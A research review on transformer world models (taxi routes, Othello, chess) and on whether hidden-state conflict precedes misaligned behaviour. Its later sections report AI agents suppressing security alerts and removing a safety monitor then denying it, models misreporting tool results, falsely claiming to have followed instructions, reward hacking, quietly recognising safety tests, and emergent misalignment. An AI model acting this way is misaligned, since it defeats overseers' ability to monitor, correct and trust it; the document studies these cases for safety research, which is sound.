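The random-walk model told different places apart almost perfectly but failed the compression test about half the time. A model whose map had very few errors could fail this often, because the test covers 2,400 turns (30 continuations of 80 turns) and one mismatch is enough to fail. For example, if mismatches were independent and occurred on one turn in 3,500, the model would pass only about half the time. The same model scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn. They took this as a reason to test long continuations, but rare errors that accumulate would produce the same pattern.

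The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm followed real streets where it could and added a new one only when a route left the real map. The resulting map had flyovers across other streets and streets that ran in impossible directions. To test whether an accurate map with occasional errors could produce such a drawing, they took correct routes and randomly relabelled turns at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan.

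### What detours did to the models

Vafa and colleagues then changed the conditions by replacing some of a model's turns with other legal ones while it was writing a route. The model had to continue from there. Random detours used any legal turn, and adversarial detours used the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. A valid way to the destination always remained. The table shows the share of valid routes.

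| Training routes | Type of detour | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
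| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-path model was even more fragile than it looks from these figures. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so at a detour rate of 1% per turn, only about a third of routes would include a detour. The fall from 0.99 to 0.69 therefore suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin a route.

MIT's 2024 news release *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of streets cut accuracy to 67%. But the experiment replaced 1% of turns and did not change the map. The release also reports that detours made all the navigation models fail, although the random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were random.

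Compression scores ranked the three models in the order in which they withstood detours, while ordinary tests couldn't tell them apart. This suggests that incoherence predicts fragility, but three models are very few, and they differ in more than coherence. A random walk often turns away from the destination, so detours resemble the random-walk model's training data. The shortest-path model's training data contained no wrong turns. The difference in training data could therefore explain both the compression scores and the detour results, even if neither affects the other.

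### Othello and seating puzzles

The same pattern appeared in Othello, a board game in which different openings can lead to the same position. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the model trained on championship games completed a valid game 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the other model.

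Training data may again be a common cause of both the incoherence and the failures. The compression test may also overstate the championship model's incoherence. An opening gives evidence of the players' skill, so a good prediction of their next moves can differ between two openings that reach the same board. The test would count that difference as incoherence.

The researchers also gave seating puzzles to large language models. Three people sit in three seats, and clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" rule out some arrangements. Two sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible should allow the same further statements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats, but its compression score was only 0.21. The paper's text states that every model scored below 0.40, but its table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B).

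These scores don't require a deep inconsistency either. A model judges up to five statements after each of two sets of clues, and it fails if its judgement of any statement differs between the two. If each judgement were independently correct 85% of the time, the two sets of judgements would agree on all five statements only 23% of the time. The experiment didn't change the conditions of the task, so it can't show whether low compression predicts failure under changed conditions. GPT-4 had the same compression score as Qwen 1.5 (72B), which solved 88% of the puzzles.

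### An accurate map in the hidden states

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the random-walk model's hidden states across many visits to each intersection, then subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that intersection. They then tried to identify the current intersection on new rides by finding the closest average. At layer 18 of 48, this method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

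To test whether the model uses this information, they edited its position. They chose two intersections, X and T, that are each one turn from the destination but require different turns. When the taxi was at X, they changed the hidden state at layer 11 to

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

where $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the two directions. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that was correct from T. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when the researchers used the directions of random intersections.

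The model also represented the streets. The researchers trained probes to predict which intersection a given turn would lead to, and at intersections left out of training, the probes were right for 89.2% of legal turns. A separate signal, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, encodes the direction of the destination. When this signal was removed, at least 99.5% of the model's turns were still legal, but the share of distant destinations the model reached fell from 94% to 23%. A model can therefore represent the streets well and still fail to reach its destination.

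The model also has to track its position, which it does by updating a running estimate from its estimates at earlier turns. When the researchers removed those earlier estimates on rides of 27 to 34 turns, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

### How stored intersections interfere

Beckmann and colleagues found directions for 4,516 intersections in the model's hidden states, each of which has 1,600 numbers. Most of the variation among those directions fits into 244 dimensions. Because there are more directions than numbers in a hidden state, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Storing many features in overlapping directions is called superposition.

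Because of the overlap, a signal for one intersection partly activates others. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48.1°, a cosine of 0.67. If the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 500, it also activates the neighbour's direction at about 334, leaving a lead of 166. If the strength drops to 170, the lead shrinks to 56, and background noise of 60 can put the wrong intersection ahead. The model then favours turns that are legal at the wrong intersection but may be illegal where the taxi is.

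Most of these slips are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. When the model confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal, and earlier position estimates can correct the error before the turn after that.

The serious failures came in unfamiliar situations. Vafa and colleagues drew their map from rides with destinations a median of 32 turns from the start, compared with 9 in ordinary training rides. In Beckmann and colleagues' sample of such long rides, the model was sometimes still at least 20 turns from the destination after making 60 or more. These situations made up only 5.4% of all situations in the sample, and 0.1% in ordinary rides, but they accounted for 57.4% of the rides that left the map. The position signal was also much weaker in these situations. This may also explain why Vafa and colleagues' test with relabelled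 turns was misleading. The test spread errors at random, whereas the model's errors clustered in particular situations and often followed the streets of a similar intersection.

Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal turns by the state of the position signal just before each one. They then removed the noise from the hidden state, leaving the true position in place, and measured how much this reduced the probability of an illegal turn.

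| State of the position signal | Share of illegal turns | Probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| An overlapping wrong intersection is strongest | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection is strongest, but wrong ones also influence the turn | 24% | 90% |
| The signal has largely broken down | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to stop the ride is active, and noise is high | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining 6% were unlucky draws, where the model had given illegal turns almost no probability. Strengthening the true position also removed 75% of the probability of illegal turns in the third group. The researchers could also cause the fault. In 400 late states with a correct position, they pushed the hidden state towards a wrong intersection that was also active. At the strongest setting, the preferred turn became illegal in 48% of cases, compared with 12% for a random push, and it was always legal at the intersection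 they had pushed towards.

These interventions worked far better than the attempts to repair written reasoning by editing hidden states, probably because the researchers knew exactly which intersection was correct. But overlap doesn't explain every failure. In the third group, which made up 49% of illegal turns under adversarial detours, the strongest wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the true one (a median cosine of 0.08). The main problem there was the loss of the position signal.

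### Why the compression test pointed to the wrong fault

Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and found that both routes decoded to the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. The failures arose later, as the sampled continuations carried the taxi into unfamiliar situations, and not because the model had put the same place in two different locations, as a failed test might suggest.

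To check this, they kept the two routes fixed at each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.983 when the destination was one to four turns away to 0.167 when it was at least 61 turns away, while illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. Across seven bands of distance, the correlation between compression and illegal turns was −0.957.

Compression therefore tracked failure closely in this experiment but misled researchers about its cause. The strength of the correlation should also be interpreted carefully, because it comes from seven averages and the researchers changed the distance, which affects both compression and failure. It doesn't show that compression could predict which of two equally long rides will go wrong. A high compression score can also be meaningless. Early in the training of a smaller model, compression reached 0.404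 when only 1.8% of rides stayed on the map, because the model made the same bad predictions after both routes.

Detours had a similar effect. A single forced turn disturbed the position signal no more than a turn the model chose itself, but repeated forced turns took the taxi along unlikely routes and kept it far from its destination, where the signal weakened. To test whether this caused failures, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the correct intersection after every turn. Arrivals under adversarial detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Losing track of position was therefore one cause of failure under detours, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed with this correction.

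The accurate map belongs only to models trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the other two.

| Training routes | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Streets read correctly | Arrivals under adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

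The 12.7% figure depends partly on the method. A linear probe identified the shortest-path model's position 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averages. But editing the position changed the model's turn as intended in at most 35.5% of cases. Vafa and colleagues may be right that this model has some information about its position but no map that it can use reliably after a detour. A low compression score could therefore come from a poor map in one model and from failure to use a good map in another.

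### A readable chessboard that the model may not use

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small models on records of chess games and then played against them. The strongest opponent looked one move ahead and chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. Every model made at least one illegal reply, although those with the largest training sets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games.

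The model trained on 16 million human games seemed fairly robust when play started from openings in its training data, where the opponent forced an illegal move in about 38% of games. When play started after 60 random legal moves, the opponent forced one in 86%. The adversarial detours that Vafa and colleagues used were about as weak as random moves, so surviving them is weak evidence of robustness in the worst case. Training on random games didn't make chess models more robust. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games, compared with 11% for the model trained on human games.

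Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board from hidden states. They used one probe to choose moves that made its reading as wrong as possible, but this was a poor way to cause illegal moves. In about 81% of the cases where the model trained on human games did make an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the board the probe had read. In those cases, the hidden state thus held enough information to rule out the move, but the model made it anyway.

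The researchers conclude that the boards their probes read play little causal role in most of the models. But their probes read only the last layer. In the taxi model, editing the position worked best at layer 11 of 48, so a chess model might use its board at a middle layer and retain little trace of it by the last.

### Training for a more coherent map

If incoherence makes models fragile, training that improves coherence should also help with detours. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a model to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token. During training, a small extra network receives the current hidden state and the next token, and predicts the hidden state that will follow. The full loss is

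$$L = L_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{state}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong token predictions. The second measures the distance between the predicted and actual hidden states, and the third compares the token probabilities that each would produce. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance among the three terms.

An ordinary transformer has access to every earlier turn, so it doesn't need to keep a complete summary of its situation in one hidden state. Next-latent prediction encourages it to do so, because the extra network receives only the current hidden state and the next turn. The table compares next-latent prediction with three other methods on the random-walk data. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens at once, and JTP is a related method. The detours replaced 75% of turns at random.

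| Training method | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token prediction | 0.64 | 95% |
| JTP | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next-latent prediction | 0.71 | 95% |

Next-latent prediction improved both compression and resistance to detours, but the other results don't support a close link between the two. Multi-token prediction had slightly lower compression than ordinary training and the same resistance to detours. JTP had half the compression of ordinary training and did no worse on detours.

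The improvement also depends on the test. When Beckmann and colleagues tested the released models under adversarial detours, the ordinary model arrived 77.5% of the time and the next-latent model 78.5%. Compression was 0.523 and 0.556 respectively. The next-latent model lost its position less often, at 0.24% of steps compared with 0.56%, even though its stored intersections overlapped more, so more overlap doesn't always mean more errors.

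Training a model to predict several future tokens can teach it false connections. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. A simple model trained to predict two steps ahead strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurs in the data, because D, like C, leads to E. To discourage this, the paper's method pulls each long-range prediction towards the model's hidden state when it follows the correct path.

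They tested it on the shortest-path taxi data. Compression rose from 0.108 to 0.143, so predictions agreed more often when two routes led to the same state. With 1% detours, the share of valid routes rose from 0.692 to 0.733. Both gains are only about twice their standard errors. About two-thirds of routes at that detour rate have no detour, so the second gain would mean that roughly one in eight of the routes ruined by detours became valid. Distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285, so a larger share of the predicted differences between states were false.

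## Does internal conflict precede misaligned behaviour?

The chess model often made illegal moves that its own hidden states could have ruled out. Anthropic saw a similar mismatch while training a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, which would work out one answer to a problem but keep writing another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 calls this "answer thrashing". It produces wrong answers rather than misconduct, but it is a rare case where researchers can identify both sides of a conflict inside a frontier model.

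### Computing 24 and writing 48

In the transcript Anthropic printed, the model has to find the area of a triangle. It repeatedly derives the correct answer, 24 cm², but writes 48 when it tries to state the result. It points out the mistake, objects in capital letters, suggests that a demon has possessed it, and finally submits 48.

Anthropic suspects that a faulty training label was the cause. The training process had mistakenly given a higher reward for 48 on this problem, so the model seems to have memorised 48 while still being able to compute 24. Thrashing often occurred on problems that were mislabelled in this way.

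Researchers traced the wrong answer with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. The graph led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. They also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Asked about a token in the problem statement, the oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

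One side of the conflict was therefore readable before the model wrote anything. But the researchers looked for it after they knew what had gone wrong, and they report this tracing for only one transcript. They mention "a number of cases" of thrashing without giving a total. The feature alone would also be a poor warning sign, because a similar feature is probably active when a model has memorised a correct answer and makes no mistake. The conflict arises only when the reasoning reaches a different number, and by then it is visible in the text.

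Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, revised the explanation two months later. Thrashing also occurred on variable names in code, so Anthropic now thinks memorised sequences in general can cause it, not just wrong answer labels. It estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovered, but it sometimes gave up and submitted something like an empty list.

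A comparison of Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, gives no sign that internal conflict leads to misaligned behaviour. An AI judge scored about 2,400 test conversations per model for internal conflict, defined as signs of tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5, yet Anthropic found a similar overall rate of misaligned behaviour in both. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the judge read only text, not the models' hidden states.

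### Emotion-like features and cheating

Anthropic also tracks features and directions in hidden states that correspond to emotion concepts, such as panic or calm. Activity in these features and directions doesn't show that the model feels anything. In Opus 4.6, a panic feature was active during thrashing, but also during many long traces in which the model expressed no distress. The feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, so thrashing can account for only a small part of its activity.

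For Mythos Preview, researchers averaged the activity of these emotion directions over 40 examples of thrashing. "Stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. "Safe", "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern. The rise is a sign of a failure already in progress rather than a predictor of one, because it coincides with the first wrong answer.

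Anthropic reports that in some other cases, activation along directions such as "desperate" rose before the model cheated. One example of cheating is reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task without doing what it asks. In one transcript, the model had to prove an unprovable inequality. Activation along "desperate" rose through the failed attempts and fell when the model settled for a trivial case by setting the free variables to zero. The model reworked this version 56 times and confidently presented an incorrect proof.

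In another transcript, a tool that the model needed returned no output. Activation along the "desperate" direction rose gradually over 847 attempts, but the model ended by drafting an apology for being unable to answer. A rise therefore came before an evasion in one transcript and an admission of failure in the other. Two transcripts are too few to establish how often cheating follows such a rise, or how often a model cheats without one. The published curves are also averages over 500 or 2,000 tokens, which makes the order of events harder to determine.

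"Desperate" is also a single pattern. A conflict between what a task demands and what the model can do might activate it, but its activity doesn't measure that conflict. It can still be useful. Anthropic has sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and fix badly framed training tasks.

### Turning hidden states into text

Features come from a fixed dictionary, so they can miss a thought that no entry describes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the dictionary by training two modified copies of a model. The first, the verbalizer (AV), receives one hidden state $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The second, the reconstructor (AR), sees only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the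 reconstruction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

They report quality as the share of variation that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 for that guess and 0.15 for the reconstruction, the score is 0.7. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

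One of the paper's cases involves a real conflict between the model's own answer and a tool's. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. The readings suggested that it had already computed 491 while reading the question. Consistent with this, an attribution graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

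Both numbers were present in the hidden states before the model misreported the tool's result. The readings mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported it, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. But they studied this transcript because the model had misreported the result. Testing whether the conflict predicts misreporting would also require transcripts in which a model had the same two numbers in its hidden states and reported the discrepancy.

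In another case, Mythos Preview used a programming shortcut that its instructions ruled out, then added a line saying it hadn't. Readings of its hidden states contradicted that line, describing it as a way to mislead whoever would grade the work. Researchers took these readings after the event too, and the example doesn't show how often similar readings appear when a model follows its instructions.

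The readings gave the longest lead time for an odder fault, in which early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the eventual language appeared in the readings well before the model wrote a word of it, while mentions of other languages stayed near zero. This signal appears before the anomaly, but it tracks the model's persistent wrong guess about the user's native language, with no sign of a competing guess.

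### Unspoken recognition of tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never said so there. It was under 1% in real conversations.

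To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took readings at 50 random tokens in each transcript's replies and flagged the transcript if any reading referred to a test. An AI grader judged the readings and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 of them. Nobody can observe what a model suspects, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected when they varied the conditions.

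The researchers first compared tests with ordinary use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The researchers then steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

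The steering result is weaker than it looks, because if researchers add a direction for "this is a test" to a hidden state, a good description should mention tests whether or not the model normally uses that information. The percentages also depend on the flagging rule. If each reading had a 0.1% chance of a false mention, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. The method can also miss cases where the model recognises a test. When Claude was tested on whether it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the method found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, partly because the sampled tokens did not cover the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

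Unspoken recognition also isn't in itself a conflict, because the output leaves out something in the hidden states without contradicting it. The readings suggest that good behaviour in some tests may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, but they don't predict that the model will misbehave.

### How the readings can be wrong

The readings often contain made-up details. One included the false claim that a prompt contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". Claims about the general theme of a text were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text, and a false claim about what a model suspects would be much harder to catch.

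The verbalizer might also make inferences of its own and describe a thought that is plausible for the situation but absent from the hidden state. This could happen because it starts as a copy of the model, and its first training examples are summaries that another Claude model wrote by guessing what a language model would be "thinking about".

A description can be good enough to reconstruct a hidden state and still be wrong about the one fact a monitor needs. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers changed one claim in each description to make it false. The altered descriptions still identified the right hidden state among 40 in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the originals. The false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, whereas using a description of a different hidden state increased it by 23.86 degrees.

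Better training may reduce invented claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training target from a single hidden state to the whole range of hidden states that fit a description. This slowed the growth of invented claims during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase in which an AI judge rewarded true claims, and the descriptions became more accurate.

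Bazzani and Mossing also tested the readings on dishonest output. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where the model invented a result without saying so. Readings from the invented passages sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the hidden states represented the result as invented while the text presented it as fact. But these readings were taken during the invention, not before it. The test also included no honest replies, so it can't give a false-alarm rate, and its results varied greatly between training runs.

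The experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), was explicitly aimed at prediction. An AI agent saw a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the output of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

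Natural language autoencoders, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve the predictions with agents from three developers. They still failed after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use them. The readings usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

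The readings did better at uncovering a motive that researchers had planted in a model. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor without access to the training data identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the readings and in under 3% without them. This suggests the readings can help investigators form hypotheses about a model already under suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues' result is more relevant to added predictive value, although they tested the effects of prompt changes rather than whether misconduct was about to occur.

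### A persona feature as an early warning

The strongest evidence of advance warning concerns the presence of one pattern, not a conflict between two. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied how training a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it behave badly in general. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

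Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. The feature with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Unlike the emotion transcripts, these experiments provide causal evidence that an internal feature affects behaviour. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 57%, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misaligned behaviour.

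To test whether the feature could give early warning of misalignment, the researchers trained models on different mixtures of good and bad data. The feature's activity rose substantially when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score showed mild misalignment only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Higher activity was therefore an early sign that training on a larger share of the same bad data would cause misalignment.

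The warning is harder to interpret for the model trained on 5% bad data. That model may have had a harmful tendency that the 44 test questions missed, or it may have been harmless and the warning a false alarm. Another experiment gives better evidence that the feature can detect misalignment the main test misses. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight in other tests.

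The feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the areas of training that Wang and colleagues examined. This result is less impressive because they had ranked the features by how much their activity rose in nine of those misaligned models. However, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100 when they separately ranked features using only the training data, so a developer might find such a feature without first having a test that elicits the misconduct.

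These results don't show the persona competing with another pattern. If the persona took over completely, a model could misbehave consistently and without internal conflict, which the "hot mess" study would count as bias rather than variance. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become less active in misaligned models and that strengthening them can restore good behaviour. This could mean one set of features has replaced the other, or that the two compete within a single reply. Averages over many prompts can't distinguish these possibilities.

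### Contradictory instructions and training signals

Researchers can create a conflict by giving a model incompatible instructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a user ask Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The readings showed that the model had registered the reward and was considering both odd and even numbers, but had not settled on either.

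They then edited the readings so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward. They converted the original and edited readings back into hidden states and added the difference to the model's hidden state at a single token. The model produced more odd numbers after this change than after a random one, so the stored information about the reward affected which instruction it followed. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it in the public version of the model. The contradiction is also plain from the prompt, so a monitor could flag it without reading hidden states.

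Karvonen and colleagues found a less obvious contradiction by editing prompts. A model had invented a file name for a tool call because the system prompt required it to reply with "NO other text", which left no room for an honest reply. When they removed that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

Contradictions can also come from training. In answer thrashing, the reward favoured one answer while the model's reasoning supported another. When Anthropic followed up the readings about language switching, it found training examples that paired English translations of prompts with replies in the original language. In both cases, researchers started from the failure and traced it back to its source. To show that contradictory training predicts failure, they would have to identify the contradictions first and then check whether the model fails more often there than elsewhere.

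### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Conflicting instructions may have contributed to two incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that one agent suppressed security alerts during an internal task, and another removed a safety monitor and later wrongly denied it. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

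According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the first agent concluded that the alerts should continue, then reversed its decision. This conflict was visible in the agents' written reasoning before the misconduct, but people examined that reasoning only afterwards. An agent may also waver this way before deciding to leave a monitor on, and the coverage gives no figure for how often that happens.

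OpenAI said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) mentions one possibility, "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes on with its task and treats a safeguard as another obstacle. Such an agent might have little internal conflict. OpenAI had described a related problem in July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which explained that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company had paused internal access to one such model and later added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

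OpenAI wants to know whether the October agents misunderstood the purpose of monitoring or tend to evade it. It plans to test agents on paired tasks, rerun them from the same point, and examine their hidden states. If nearly every rerun removes the monitor, the agent's decision was already settled by that point. If only a few do, the removal was close to chance, and a conflict in the hidden states would be more plausible. The October reports from Help Net Security, Reuters and ABC Audio describe plans for further tests but give no measurements of hidden states.

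## What can make the link look stronger than it is?

OpenAI plans to rerun its agents from the same point, which can show whether a failure was already determined there. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale for mathematics in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They used the reruns to examine what a hidden-state probe detects when it predicts wrong answers, and compared their probes with methods that use no hidden states. The main probe scored well on the usual measure, but simpler methods came close to it or matched it.

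### Three ways to reach a wrong answer

The researchers gave 35,854 hard problems to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and collected 144,000 reasoning traces from each. About 20% of the smaller model's traces and 17% of the larger one's ended in wrong answers. For each wrong trace, they took the text up to a given step, had the model continue from there 8 or 16 times, and recorded the share of continuations that reached the right answer. They did this for the first few steps and for every second step after that.

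A low share at one step doesn't mean that the trace is lost, because the model may notice its mistake later. They therefore used the highest share at the current step or any later one:

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t}\ \hat{p}_{t'}$$

where $\hat{p}_{t'}$ is the share of successful continuations from step $t'$. A trace is lost at the first step where $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less. Suppose the shares at the start and after each of four steps are 0.5, 0.625, 0, 0.25 and 0. No continuation from the second step succeeded, but a quarter of those from the third did. The values of $V^*_t$ are 0.625, 0.625, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so the trace was lost at the fourth step.

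In some wrong traces, the right answer was out of reach before the first step, which suggests that the problem was beyond the model's ability. Subhnil and colleagues call these capability gaps. In near misses, the right answer stayed within reach to the end. The rest were single-step failures, in which the right answer was within reach until one step and out of reach from then on. For the 8B model, about 53% of wrong traces were capability gaps, 38% single-step failures and 9% near misses.

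The three kinds of error need different fixes. Retrying the last step may fix a near miss, while a single-step failure requires going back further, and a capability gap may require a stronger model. A label that records only that the final answer was wrong doesn't distinguish between them.

### One score for different failures

The main probe, trained on such labels, read layers 23 and 24 at every step and predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. For the 8B model, it missed about 78% of wrong traces, meaning that it gave them at least a 50% chance of being right. It missed 81% of single-step failures, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses.

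The miss rates are high partly because of the 50% cutoff. Five in six traces were right, so a well-calibrated probe will seldom rate a trace as more likely wrong than right. Comparing kinds of failure is more informative. After the researchers adjusted for length, difficulty, answer position and the initial chance of success, the 8B probe was 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a single-step failure than a near miss. For the 4B model, the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance for an effect to count.

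The first 8B probe rated a random single-step failure as more likely to be right than a random near miss 76% of the time. A possible explanation is that a model that can no longer recover has settled on its wrong answer, so its hidden states resemble those of a model that has settled on a right one. Another probe from the same paper casts doubt on any explanation of this kind. It used the same layers, but for wrong traces it learned to predict the share of successful continuations instead of the final label, and it rated the single-step failure higher 40% of the time.

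The second probe's training target probably explains its ordering, because near misses by definition have a higher share of successful continuations at the end. The two probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. Either way, the hidden states alone don't determine which kind of failure ranks as closer to correct.

### Difficulty and length as hidden causes

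The main probe may have succeeded partly by recognising hard problems. To test this, Subhnil and colleagues removed the part of its score that they could predict from trace length, difficulty, the source of the problem and two features of the answer. The AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model, so these variables explained some but not all of the signal.

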